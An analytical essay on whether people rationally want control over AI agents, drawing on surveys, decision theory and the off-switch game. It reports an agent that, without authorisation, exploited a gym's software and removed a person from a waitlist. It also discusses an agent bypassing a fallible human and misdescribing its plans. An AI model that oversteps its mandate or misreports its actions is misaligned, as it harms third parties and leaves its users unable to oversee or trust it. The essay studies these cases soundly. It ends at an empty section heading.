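# Whether people are rational to want human control over AI, and how to design delegation to agents accordingly

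## What people ask for when they ask for human control

Human control over artificial intelligence is the idea that people should make the important decisions, or at least be able to reverse them. For years this idea raised few practical questions for ordinary users. According to *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a British government analysis, most consumer AI has worked as a tool that supports users' decisions but leaves them to coordinate, monitor and act. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for the fastest route still drives the car.

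AI agents change that. They are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps and act on other systems for a person. In an example from the Associated Press' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), a chatbot helps word an email, whereas an agent can receive a colleague's message, work out what its user might want to say and send the reply. Such agents are now consumer products. Meta released Muse in the United States in September 2026, and OpenAI announced its own agents, "dots", later that month, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Newsroom America reported that in November Google began rolling out a mode for its Gemini assistant that calls businesses, analyses utility bills and completes purchases.

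### What handing over a task involves

Suppose Ruth's sister is getting married in another city. Ruth tells her agent to get her to the wedding for under $600, pay the household bills as they fall due, and answer the messages she has no time for. This is delegation, which means handing a decision or task to someone or something else, with authority to act.

Ruth gives the agent authority in several parts. It needs access to her mailbox, her calendar and some means of payment. According to Arab News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in US with app integration*, Muse users choose which apps the agent connects to and can revoke access at any time. Ruth may also set limits, such as the spending caps that Google offers. The agent then decides which steps to take. It compares fares, fills in forms and writes the note to the landlord. It can do this while Ruth is teaching, because Muse runs on a simulated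 computer in the cloud and keeps working when nobody is watching. Some actions need her approval. Meta added a separate agent that monitors what Muse plans to do and in certain cases prompts it to ask for authorization. Ruth will discover other actions only afterwards, when the ticket may be non-refundable and the landlord has read the note.

An agent's deployer is whoever puts it into use and sets its permissions. Here, Meta does most of this by deciding which actions trigger an approval request, and Ruth does a little when she connects her apps.

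The choice of means is the part of authority that people most easily overlook. The Indian Express reported that an Australian man asked his agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. Without his authorisation, the agent exploited weaknesses in the gym's software, made reservations weeks before bookings opened and removed a person ahead of him on the list.

After a story like this almost anyone will agree that humans should stay in control. They may not be agreeing to the same thing.

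### Three separate wishes

Ruth is glad to let the agent handle her electricity bill, but she wants to write the message to her sister herself. She wants retained control, which means keeping a decision for oneself, or keeping the power to approve, change or stop it. She would not let a human secretary write the message either, so her objection is not to machines in particular. She also has no opinion on whether an engineer at Meta can halt the agent.

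Her father is facing an operation and wants to leave the choice of procedure entirely to a surgeon, a person who has looked at him. He has never wondered who can switch off the hospital's scheduling software. He has a preference for a human helper, which means he wants a person rather than an AI to do a task or make a decision that he is handing over anyway.

Some people want human final authority, meaning that a person can always overrule or stop the AI. For example, a passenger on a driverless train might not want to drive or miss having a driver, but would get off at the next stop if they learned that nobody in the control room could stop the train.

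Retained control and human final authority coincide when the person who can overrule the agent is the one who delegated to it, as when Ruth has a stop button on her phone. If somebody else holds the button, a human has final authority but Ruth has not retained control. Human authority can even reduce her control, as when a bank employee freezes a payment that her agent made on her instructions. Delegating to a human instead of an AI doesn't guarantee her control either. A travel agent with her card number can ignore her wishes as thoroughly as software can, and may be harder to stop.

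It also matters whose decision it was to begin with. When Ruth applies for a loan and the bank lets an AI assess her, the bank is delegating its own decision. Ruth cannot keep that decision for herself, but she can ask that a person assess her or be able to reverse the result. Much of the polling on human control concerns people in Ruth's position, and those results do not apply to people who delegate their own decisions.

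### How common each wish is

The most direct figures on how much control people want to keep over personal agents come from an October 2026 British survey commissioned by the public relations firm Eskenzi PR. TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’* reports that 34% of respondents would not be comfortable giving an agent any control over their daily lives, while about one in ten would give it total control. Eskenzi specialises in cybersecurity, an industry that benefits from worry about unsafe software, and "total control" is vague enough that TechRadar's writer had to guess at its meaning. Still, the consultancy EY got a similar number from a differently worded question. City AM's *Britain is using AI, but wants a human boss* reports EY's finding that 14% of British consumers would be comfortable relying on fully autonomous AI. The Eskenzi respondents were less keen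 on the responsibility that usually goes with control. Only 18% thought the user should answer for an agent that breaks the law, while 40% would blame the company that built it.

Work is the area with the most detailed evidence. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs, 844 tasks in all, and had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks. Both groups used a five-point Human Agency Scale that the team devised:

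- H1: the agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- H3: agent and human are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Workers placed 47.5% of the tasks higher on this scale than the experts did. The two groups agreed on 26.9%, and workers saw less need for a human than the experts did in the remaining quarter or so. Equal partnership was the workers' most common rating in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only occupation whose members mostly chose H5.

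The survey asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which calls for a forecast, although Shao and colleagues describe the ratings as levels that workers desire. The 47.5% is therefore not necessarily the share of tasks on which workers want more control than they need. A worker who answers H4 may want to be rid of the task but expect the software to do it badly, in which case the gap between workers and experts is a disagreement about what AI can do. The recorded interviews partly support this interpretation. Of the 28% of participants who voiced fears or other negative feelings about AI in their work, 45% mentioned distrust of its accuracy or reliability, while 16.3% mentioned its lack of human qualities. The experts were rating the systems of early 2025, which were much weaker than the agents now on sale.

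Workers in the same survey also rated how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do it completely. This comes closer to measuring a preference because it takes the AI's ability as given. The average rating fell on the favourable side of the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks. Workers were less willing to give up tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and tasks where they feared for their jobs (−0.22). Both correlations are weak, and fear for one's job is more a worry about income than about control. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks had a favourable average rating. One participant there was happy for AI to take over the tedious parts of the workflow but added, "No content creation." *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) found across 45 scenarios that willingness also depends heavily on the task outside paid work.

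Support is higher for access to a human helper. In the spring of 2026, researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked 2,122 American adults whether they wanted a legal right to deal with a real person. According to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026), 79% wanted it in medical and mental health care, 76% in legal proceedings, 74% in education and essential services, and 73% in government. Support crossed party lines and included people who view AI favourably. Wanting this right doesn't necessarily mean wanting to deal with a person every time. Someone may renew prescriptions through software all year and want the right only for when something goes wrong. The right also had 79% support for cases where an AI "decides against you", which sounds like a demand for appeal, so the poll partly measures the wish for human final authority too.

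Most people say they want human control over AI when the question is general. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, though the question did not specify how the switch would work. EY (2026) surveyed more than 18,000 people in 23 markets and found that 66% call human oversight essential.

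Questions about specific decisions show, as general questions do not, that many people want AI kept out altogether. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call on any of these without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% said AI should not be used in these decisions at all. Only 34% would let it assist with hiring without making the final call, and 26% with parole. An employer who lets software rank applicants and has a manager sign off on the list keeps final authority with a human, but does not give the largest group what it asked for, which is people doing the judging from the start.

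### What the answers can and cannot show

These surveys show that demand for human control is broad and does not come only from people who avoid AI, since 72% of the Rutgers sample had used a major AI tool. They are much weaker evidence of how strong the demand is, because respondents can agree that there should be an off switch without giving anything up. The 79% who want a right to a person in medical care have not said how much longer they would wait for one or how many extra errors they would accept.

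Poll results also depend on wording. When the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of AI in eight different ways, support ranged from 59% to 78%. It also asked voters about a ban on local data centers, worded identically but paired with two different alternatives. Support for the ban was 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative included safeguards. A 19-point shift doesn't mean voters have no preference, but nobody should design a product around the exact figure.

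What people do with AI is limited evidence of how much control they want. EY reports that 16% of its respondents had used AI that acts without human intervention in the previous six months and that 10% had let an agent buy something for them, and it presents this as adoption getting ahead of confidence. But the figures don't show that anyone is contradicting themselves, because a third of the sample did not call oversight essential, and all the users of autonomous AI could come from that third. Even someone who does call it essential may sensibly let an agent restock the kitchen and want a human judge in court. The Indian Express describes a study of hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, in which people mostly delegated mundane jobs such as editing documents and searching for products. These users were early adopters, and we can't tell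 from the records why they delegated those jobs or which others they refused to hand over.

The reason behind a preference matters most in judging it, but a plain survey question seldom reveals that reason. "I want a human" can mean that the speaker expects the AI to do worse, or that the speaker would want a human however well the AI did. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard tried to separate the two by having 2,357 American adults rate a sample of occupations twice, once with AI as it stood and once imagining AI that did the job better and more cheaply than a person. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%, which suggests that much of the resistance depended on how well people expected AI to perform. Resistance to automating the work of clergy, childcare workers and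 therapists did not change.

Quinnipiac University pollsters put a similar supposition to 1,397 adults for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asking whom they would want to rely on if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Only 3% chose the AI alone, 81% chose the AI together with a human, and 14% chose the human alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, took this as a sign of low trust in AI. The 81% are easy to defend, because a second reader can catch what the first one misses, so the AI and a human together may be more accurate than the AI alone. The 14% are harder to defend on grounds of accuracy, because they chose the reader that the question had made less accurate. Perhaps they did not believe the premise, or perhaps they wanted somebody who could explain the result and answer for it. Psychologists use the term "algorithm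 aversion" when people rely less on an algorithm than on a human who performs no better, which makes the preference sound like a condition to be cured. Ruth, with her message to her sister, would reject that description, and so would her father. But they, like the 14%, still have to explain whether they have a reason for wanting a human in charge, or only a feeling, if the AI does the job as well.

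## How to tell whether the preference is rational

Someone who suspects that the wish for control is only a feeling can argue like this:

1. Control matters only for the results it brings.
2. The AI's results are at least as good as the person's own.
3. People still want control.
4. So the preference does not serve their goals. It is psychological and not instrumentally rational.

A preference is instrumentally rational if it suits a person's goals, given what they have reason to believe. A debunking argument traces a preference to its causes and concludes that nobody need take it seriously. If such an argument succeeds against the preference for human control, a company that adds approval buttons to its agents makes users happier but no safer, much as a hotel does when it skips the number 13 in labeling its floors.

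The conclusion follows only if all the premises are true of the same person, and for many people they aren't.

### Testing the premises

Most surveys find that people still want control, but the debunker's argument requires people who want it even while accepting that the AI does as well as they would. People who doubt an AI's results have an ordinary reason to want control, and much of the resistance to automation that Friis and Riley recorded faded once people imagined an AI that did the job better. The 14% in the Quinnipiac poll who chose a human alone over a more accurate AI are better examples for the debunker, provided they accepted the premise that the AI was more accurate.

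Whether the premise about results holds depends on how one measures them. Suppose Ruth's agent finds a flight to the wedding for $410. Ruth would have paid $450 to sit with her cousin, but she didn't think to tell the agent. The agent got a lower fare than she would have, but a flight she wanted less. Averages can also mislead. An agent might handle 95 of 100 household bills better than Ruth and get the other five wrong in ways she would notice at a glance. The agent with Ruth checking its work would then do better than either of them alone. To judge whether control is worth having, one therefore has to compare the supervised agent with the unsupervised one, rather than the agent with the human.

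Even if the unsupervised agent performs best, Ruth may have no way of knowing that. She isn't acting against her goals when she declines to rely on an agent whose record she has never seen.

The words "at least as good" also cover ties, but the debunker's argument has force only where the AI does better. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, the philosopher John Broome (1993) states that if one act leads to a result you prefer, and you have no intrinsic preference between the two acts themselves, it is irrational to prefer the other act. If Ruth and her agent would pay a bill equally well, counting her time and trouble, neither result is better. She therefore doesn't violate this principle by paying it herself, and her preference is at worst pointless. Once we count the time the AI saves, though, it may do better in most cases.

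Broome's proviso about intrinsic preference introduces the premise that control matters only for its results. The instrumental value of control is its worth for the results it brings, and its intrinsic value is its worth to a person apart from those results. Plenty of control has only instrumental value, as steering a shopping trolley does for most adults. But someone doing a crossword doesn't copy the printed solution, although that would be faster and more accurate, because she wants to fill in the grid herself. Some philosophers have made larger claims for the intrinsic value of control. Kant counted self-control as part of a person's inner worth, though he thought it good without qualification only in someone with a good will. Martha Nussbaum includes control over one's environment among ten capabilities that are worth having as ends.

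Whether control is good in itself depends on who controls what. Most people think it is bad for one adult to control another, even if the arrangement runs smoothly. If an agent writes to Ruth's sister in Ruth's name, its messages are close to being Ruth's own conduct, so she has a claim to control them, but she has no similar claim to control her sister's replies.

A debunker might answer that the crossword solver does get a result, the satisfaction of having solved it. If satisfaction at having done something oneself counts as a result, then control may well matter only for its results, but the premise that the AI's results are as good is false, because an AI that does the crossword for her doesn't give her that satisfaction. If such satisfactions don't count, the AI's results may be as good, but the debunker has given no reason to think that only results matter. The argument looks strong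 only if "results" means different things in the two premises.

### Why a psychological cause is not a fault

The debunker is also wrong to conclude that the preference isn't rational just because it has a psychological explanation. Everything anyone wants has one, including the wish to be rich or to stay alive.

Learning what causes a belief can be a good reason to drop it. Suppose Martin believes he drives more safely than his car's software only because he feels calm with his hands on the wheel. He would believe this whatever the accident figures were, so he shouldn't trust the belief. Desires are different because they aren't claims about facts. If biologists showed that people like making their own decisions because ancestors who did so ate better, nobody would have to stop liking it, just as nobody has to stop wanting food after learning why people get hungry.

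David Hume drew the same distinction in 1740, in a passage that Mamou (2018) quotes in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. For a desire to be unreasonable, Hume wrote, it "must be accompani'd with some false judgement", and even then only the judgement is, strictly speaking, unreasonable. A psychological explanation of the wish for control can therefore undermine the wish if it rests on a belief, as Martin's does, but not if someone simply likes to decide.

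### What counts as irrational

Philosophers use several standards of rationality, and a wish for control can meet one and fail another. The simplest standard is whether the wish fits the person's own goals. In his essay "Rationality", Broome gives two examples of what rationality requires: intending the means to the ends one intends, and not holding contradictory beliefs. Suppose a traveler is determined to spend less than $600 and knows that she overspends whenever she books her own travel. If she insists on booking it anyway, for no other reason, she fails this standard. Such failures are real even if all reasons depend on a person's own desires. *What's Special about Humeanism* allows that people sometimes have no motivation to do what they judge they have most reason to do.

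The standard of fitness to goals takes a person's goals as given, and Hume thought that any standard of reason must. In his view, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, or to prefer what you admit is your own lesser good. If a wish to decide for yourself is basic, meaning that it doesn't derive from some further aim, then it can't be unreasonable, however bad the consequences. On this view, if their wishes are basic, neither Ruth's preference about her letter nor that of a driver who would rather crash than let the software brake is unreasonable. Many people will feel that a standard that treats the two alike is too lenient.

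Broome calls people extreme Humeans if they accept only Hume's claim that no single preference is irrational. Moderate Humeans add that some preferences can't rationally go together. Under the best-known requirement, transitivity, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. This applies to preferences about control too. If Ruth would rather approve a payment than just be told about it, and would rather be told than not be told, she shouldn't prefer not being told to approving it.

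One can also ask whether a preference would survive full information and careful reflection. The economist Maurice Allais presented two choices to the statistician L. J. Savage, whose axioms underlie much of decision theory. In the first, Savage preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, he preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together these answers broke one of his own axioms. To see why, Savage imagined each choice as a lottery with a hundred tickets. Eighty-nine of them pay the same whichever option he takes, $500,000 in the first choice and nothing in the second, so only the other eleven can matter. In both choices, those eleven offer either $500,000 on every ticket or $2.5 million on ten tickets and nothing on one. Savage concluded that he had made a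 mistake and changed his second answer.

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, examine this episode alongside the claim of some behavioural economists that they can identify the "latent" preferences of people who violate the usual requirements. Savage changed his own mind after looking at an argument he found convincing. An engineer who decides that Ruth "really" wants the agent to write her letter, because that would make her preferences tidier, has not shown that Ruth would agree on reflection. Someone else might look at Savage's hundred tickets and keep both original answers, on the ground that ending up with nothing is worse after turning down a certain fortune. Reflection is good at exposing what a person herself recognises as mistakes, but less good at settling what she should care about. No one has full information either, so in practice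 one has to make do with something like a month's trial of the agent and a look at its record.

### Whether "chosen by me" changes the result

The debunker treats a letter Ruth writes and an identical one her agent writes as the same result reached in two ways. But Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that people's preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. In an earlier example of Sen's, which Mamou retells, a friend offers a guest two desserts and will eat whichever one she leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when offered a small apple and a big one, she politely takes the small one. She would rather have the big one but doesn't want to grab it. If her friend handed it to her, she could enjoy it with a clear conscience. So someone who cares how a choice comes about doesn't always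 want to make it herself.

Sen also argues that people often have to choose before they have finished weighing the options. Someone in that position has no settled preference for an agent to carry out. If Ruth doesn't know whether to mention their late mother in her letter, she may find out only by trying to write the sentence.

Expected utility theory can accommodate an intrinsic preference for control if outcomes are described finely enough. If "a letter from Ruth" and "an identical letter from her agent" are two different outcomes, Ruth can rank one above the other and satisfy every axiom. *Taking a Load Off* (Korting, 2019) states that the standard theory makes no room for such preferences, because it assumes that people judge options by their consequences regardless of context. That is true of the theory as economists normally apply it.

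Broome worked out what is at stake in that move with the case of Maurice, which Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, sets out. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly. His preferences run in a circle. They stop doing so if one counts staying at home as two outcomes. His ranking from best to worst is then:

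- staying at home without cowardice
- Rome
- mountaineering
- staying at home as a coward

Maurice looks reasonable after all, and transitivity survives.

But anyone can make the same move. Filipović describes an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of peculiar feelings about the pairings. This is foolish, given his aim. Yet Herb can satisfy transitivity by splitting the Fiat investment into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" and ranking them separately. If people may divide outcomes however they like, transitivity rules out no pattern of preferences. Someone could then excuse any wish for control, however foolish, by adding "and I chose it" to each outcome.

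Broome replies that outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Cowardice is a justifier because it makes staying at home worse, but the name of the company Herb turned down is not, because it doesn't affect his return. Broome also states this as a requirement of indifference, under which a person must not prefer either of two outcomes unless some difference between them justifies the preference. Either way, he gives up Hume's position, because somebody has to judge which differences are worth caring about.

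Filipović thinks we can't apply this test without arguing in a circle. In a variant of the story, Maurice will watch a documentary about mountains if he stays at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Feeling silly is a justifier if it makes staying at home worse in a way that Maurice may rationally care about, but that is what the test was meant to determine. And if feeling silly counts, it's hard to say why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen doesn't.

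The difficulty is real for passing feelings but much smaller for authorship. In many situations, people care who wrote an apology or a wedding speech, whatever the alternatives are. Herb dislikes Fiat only when Volkswagen is on offer, and this dislike works against the one thing he says he wants. Broome has no formula for finding justifiers, but one can at least ask whether a person cares about the same difference elsewhere and whether caring about it fits her other aims. Ruth's concern with writing to her sister herself passes both tests easily.

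Another philosopher, James Dreier, tried to avoid judging what is worth caring about. According to Mamou, Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares about how mountaineering relates to staying at home. He would test the answer with a choice that could never really arise, between going mountaineering and staying at home after turning down Rome. Mamou objects that this question about mountaineering would miss what matters to Mauricette, who has the same circular preferences for another reason. She feels homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home.

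The objection has practical consequences for anyone who asks people about control. Ruth might want to be the letter's author, to have the last word on it, or to spend an evening thinking about her sister. An agent that interviewed her for an hour and then wrote a draft might give her enough time to think about her sister, and an approval button would give her the last word, but neither would make her the author. Whichever of the three she wanted, she would answer yes to a question such as "Do you want to stay in control of your messages?"

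Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes a description of the options that captures what matters to the person, and can't be used to judge whether that description is legitimate. Filipović would instead give up the finer descriptions and accept that requirements such as transitivity hold in some domains and not in others. Ruth's preference is rational whichever of them is right, since she cares about something definite that justifies a preference by any ordinary judgement. Philosophers would disagree about a man who insists on tapping "approve" for each of 400 bank transactions, reads none of them, and says only that he likes to be the one who tapped. Hume would accept the man's preference without further justification, while Broome would want to know what is good about the tapping. Hume's view seems right if the question is whether the man is irrational, since he isn't confused about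 anything and gets what he wants. But if his tapping delays other people's payments, they may fairly ask him what is good about it.

### Four verdicts

A wish for control may be instrumentally justified, based on a false belief, intrinsic and consistent, or inconsistent. These four verdicts apply to a person's reason for wanting control, so two people who make the same choice can receive different verdicts, and someone with two reasons can receive two.

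Suppose Helen, who sings in a choir, has early throat cancer. An AI system predicts, more accurately than her doctors can, that 88 out of 100 patients like her will be alive in five years if they have an operation, and 85 if they have radiotherapy. It ranks treatments by survival, so it recommends the operation, which would probably end her singing. Helen would accept a three-point lower chance of survival to keep her voice. If she makes the decision, she will choose radiotherapy, which serves her goals better. Her wish to decide is therefore instrumentally justified, even though the system forecasts better than she or her doctors can. This gives her a reason to make the final choice, but not to redo the forecasts. She would no longer have that reason if the system asked about her voice and gave it as much weight as she does, though she might have another reason for wanting to choose.

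Martin, the driver, wants to keep driving himself because he thinks he is safer than the software. Suppose that on the roads he uses, drivers like him crash twice as often as the software does. His wish for control is then based on a false belief, and the way to confirm this is to show him the figures. If he then hands over the driving, he wanted control for the sake of safety. If he believes the figures and still wants to drive because he enjoys it, he has a second reason, which must be judged separately.

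A false belief doesn't automatically make Martin irrational. In *Practical reason*, Broome separates being rational from doing what one ought to do. According to his summaries in *Publications to 5 July 2023*, whether people are rational depends only on their minds, while whether they do as they ought can depend on facts outside them. If Martin has read only news reports of software crashes, he may be rational but wrong. If he has seen the comparison and dismisses it because driving feels safer, he is unreasonable, though, as Hume said, the fault is in the judgement and not in the desire.

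False beliefs of this kind can look like a preference for control itself. Participants in Korting's experiment had a chance to buy extra time on a word puzzle. They named the highest fixed price for the time that they would accept instead of a lottery, which would either offer the time at a low price or not offer it at all. On average, they named higher prices than Korting predicted for people who placed no value on control itself. But the motives they described are consistent with overestimating how much being able to buy the time would earn them.

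We can test whether Ruth, the letter writer, values writing the letter for its own sake by removing her instrumental reasons. Suppose the agent has read all her old letters and produces, word for word, the one she would have written. Suppose too that her sister will never find out, so nobody's feelings are at risk. If Ruth knows all this and still wants to write the letter, she isn't mistaken about the results or trying to improve them, so her preference is intrinsic. It is also consistent, because she writes her own condolence notes and birthday cards and lets the agent deal with the landlord. She would let the agent write the letter if writing it herself meant missing her flight, but that is consistent too, because a person can value something for its own sake and value other things more. The test doesn't show how much Ruth would give up to write the letter herself, and she might refuse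 to spend more than an evening on it.

Owen has an agent that moves money between his accounts. He pays $5 to switch it from acting alone to asking for his approval. The same evening, having learned nothing new, he pays $5 to switch it back. He now has the arrangement he started with and $10 less. If A is the agent acting alone, C is Owen approving each transfer, and "≻" means "he prefers", his preferences are:

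A ≻ A − $10 ≻ C − $5 ≻ A

The first step holds because Owen would rather keep his money, and the other two are his trades in reverse order. By transitivity, he prefers A to itself, which is impossible. Someone could also sell him the same two switches repeatedly, and he would lose money each time. Filipović notes that defenders of transitivity use such "money pumps" to argue that people who violate it are open to certain loss.

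Owen might object that control is a different thing when he has it than when he lacks it. Herb makes the same move, and Broome's reply applies here too: not having something isn't by itself a reason to want it. But many people who switch back and forth are unlike Owen. Some find approving forty transfers a month tedious and change their minds. Some want to approve transfers while they are buying a house but not afterwards. Others would demand more money to give up control than they would pay to get it, though Korting found only limited evidence of this gap. Such people can't be drained of money in this way, because they tend to stay with whatever they have. The bank would record two switches and two payments for Owen, and could record exactly the same for a customer who tried approving transfers for an evening and hated it.

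## How to count the practical reasons for keeping control

Ruth insists on approving her agent's purchases because she expects to stop some bad ones. This reason is practical, whereas she wants to write to her sister for its own sake. She can work out whether approval is worthwhile with a short calculation based on how often the agent errs, how much the errors cost, how many she would notice and how long she spends checking.

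### What a perfect veto is worth

The calculation starts from a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a game between a human and a robot that aims to do whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action. It can take the action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

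Let U be the value of the action to the human compared with doing nothing, so that U is positive if the action is good for her and negative if it is bad. The robot has only probabilities for the different values of U. E[U] is their average, weighted by those probabilities, and max(x, y) means the larger of x and y. A human who makes no errors allows the action when U is above zero and stops it when U is below zero, so waiting produces max(U, 0). Without her judgement, one has to settle for a blanket policy. Always acting is worth E[U] on average, and never acting is worth 0. The veto is therefore worth

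E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This can't be negative. In every case max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as what either blanket policy yields. The value is zero only if the action can never turn out badly or can never turn out well, because then the human would always give the same answer.

Suppose Ruth's agent proposes to swap her train ticket to the airport for a cheaper one. With probability 0.8 the swap saves her $10. With probability 0.2 the new train is too slow and she has to take a taxi, which leaves her $30 worse off. If the agent acts without review, each swap is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = $2 on average. If Ruth has a perfect veto, she blocks every bad swap, and each proposal is worth 0.8 × 10 = $8 on average, so the veto adds $6 per proposal.

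Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised the game to find out when a robot has reason to leave its off switch alone. Because this robot aims only at the human's good, its incentive to wait equals the veto's value to the human. The incentive comes from the robot's uncertainty about U, so a robot that is certain of U has reason to bypass any human who might decide wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the robot announces its real plan. If an agent describes a slow train as a fast one, Ruth's veto is worth much less than $6.

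### When the reviewer makes mistakes

People do err, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler couldn't recognise a fault in its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

They also worked out how much waiting gains when the human is fallible, on the assumption that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

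Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Δ is the gain from waiting. π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the switch went off at random. The first term offsets this loss, and it is large when the robot is very unsure and the human is good at telling helpful actions from harmful ones. So a veto loses value if the human becomes less discerning or the robot becomes more certain of what the human wants.

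For a particular decision it is easier to count the errors directly. Let c be the catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops. Let f be the share of good actions she wrongly refuses, and r the cost of reviewing one proposal, which is mostly her time. In the ticket example the good swaps contribute $8 on average, of which she loses the share f. The bad swaps cost $6, of which she saves the share c. With review, each proposal is worth

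8(1 − f) − 6(1 − c) − r = 2 + 6c − 8f − r

The unreviewed agent was worth $2, so review adds 6c − 8f − r. If Ruth catches half of the bad swaps (c = 0.5) and refuses 3% of the good ones (f = 0.03), the gain is 2.76 − r. Review is therefore worthwhile if it costs her less than $2.76 per proposal, which is about eight minutes of her time at $20 an hour.

| Reviewer | c | f | Gain before the cost of reviewing |
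|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 1 | 0 | $6.00 |
| Ruth | 0.5 | 0.03 | $2.76 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | $0.00 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | −$1.00 |
| Refuses everything | 1 | 1 | −$2.00 |

This calculation doesn't require Ruth to be better than the agent at choosing tickets. Before subtracting the value of her time, her review has a net benefit whenever she is more than a third likelier to refuse a bad swap than a good one.

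The sum changes as agents improve. If only one swap in a hundred goes wrong, the same reviewer gains 0.01 × 30 × 0.5 − 0.99 × 10 × 0.03, or about −$0.15. She would do harm even if her time were free, because she loses more value by rejecting good swaps than she saves by stopping bad ones. But if the rare bad swap makes her miss the flight and costs $600, review gains about $2.70, nearly as much as in the original example. A low error rate therefore doesn't by itself make review pointless, because the expected loss is the error rate multiplied by the size of the loss.

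The burden of review also depends on how often the agent asks. If Ruth's agent asked about every step of every booking, she would incur r many times over. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the trade-off for designers. A robot that is too sure of what an irrational human wants has less incentive to let her switch it off, while one that is too unsure asks so often that it is too inefficient to be useful. The 50% catch rate is also an assumption. With f at 3%, review is worthless once c falls to 4%, and we would have to measure real reviewers to know which ones do better than that.

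### When the agent has other aims

The robot in the off-switch game aims only at the human's good. Principal–agent theory, a branch of economics, studies cases where one person (the principal, such as an employer) delegates to another (the agent) whose interests differ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an artificial agent has no inherent conflict of interest with its user. Its aims differ from hers because nobody can specify an objective that produces the right behaviour in every situation, just as nobody can write a contract that covers every eventuality. A commercial agent may also have an ordinary conflict of interest if the company behind it earns commission on what it books.

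The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A manager who knows much less than her subordinate tends to approve whatever he recommends, so she has formal authority but he has real authority. In their model, keeping the final say also gives a subordinate who expects to be overruled less reason to gather information. Software doesn't need that incentive, so this drawback may largely disappear when the subordinate is an AI. But a user who approves proposals she can't assess still has only formal authority.

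Another economist, Wouter Dessein (2002), asked when a principal should let a better-informed agent decide, and when she should ask the agent for advice but keep the decision herself. Suppose Ruth's best departure time is equally likely to be any time between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., and only the agent can work out which. The agent favours flights one hour later than the best one, because they pay more commission. If Ruth delegates, she always flies an hour later than is best. If she decides alone, her best choice is noon, which is off by three hours on average.

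Asking for advice helps less than one might expect. If Ruth believed an exact recommendation, the agent would add an hour to it. In a model like Dessein's, she can trust the agent only to say whether the best time is before or after ten. She then books the 8 a.m. or the 2 p.m. flight and is off by an hour and forty minutes on average. So she does best to delegate, even though she knows the agent is biased. If the agent favoured flights four hours later than the best one, its advice would be useless and she would do better to choose noon herself. Dessein's general result is that delegating beats asking for advice and then deciding, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to what the principal doesn't know.

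Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than delegating outright, except when their conflict of interest is extreme. Unlike the perfect veto in the off-switch game, a veto can hurt here because the agent anticipates it and shapes its proposals to get past it, so they carry less information. The result therefore depends on the agent giving strategic advice that the principal can't check. If Ruth can see all the flights and the commission on each, or if the agent reports honestly whatever its bias, she does better to ask first and then decide.

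### Agents that exceed their mandate

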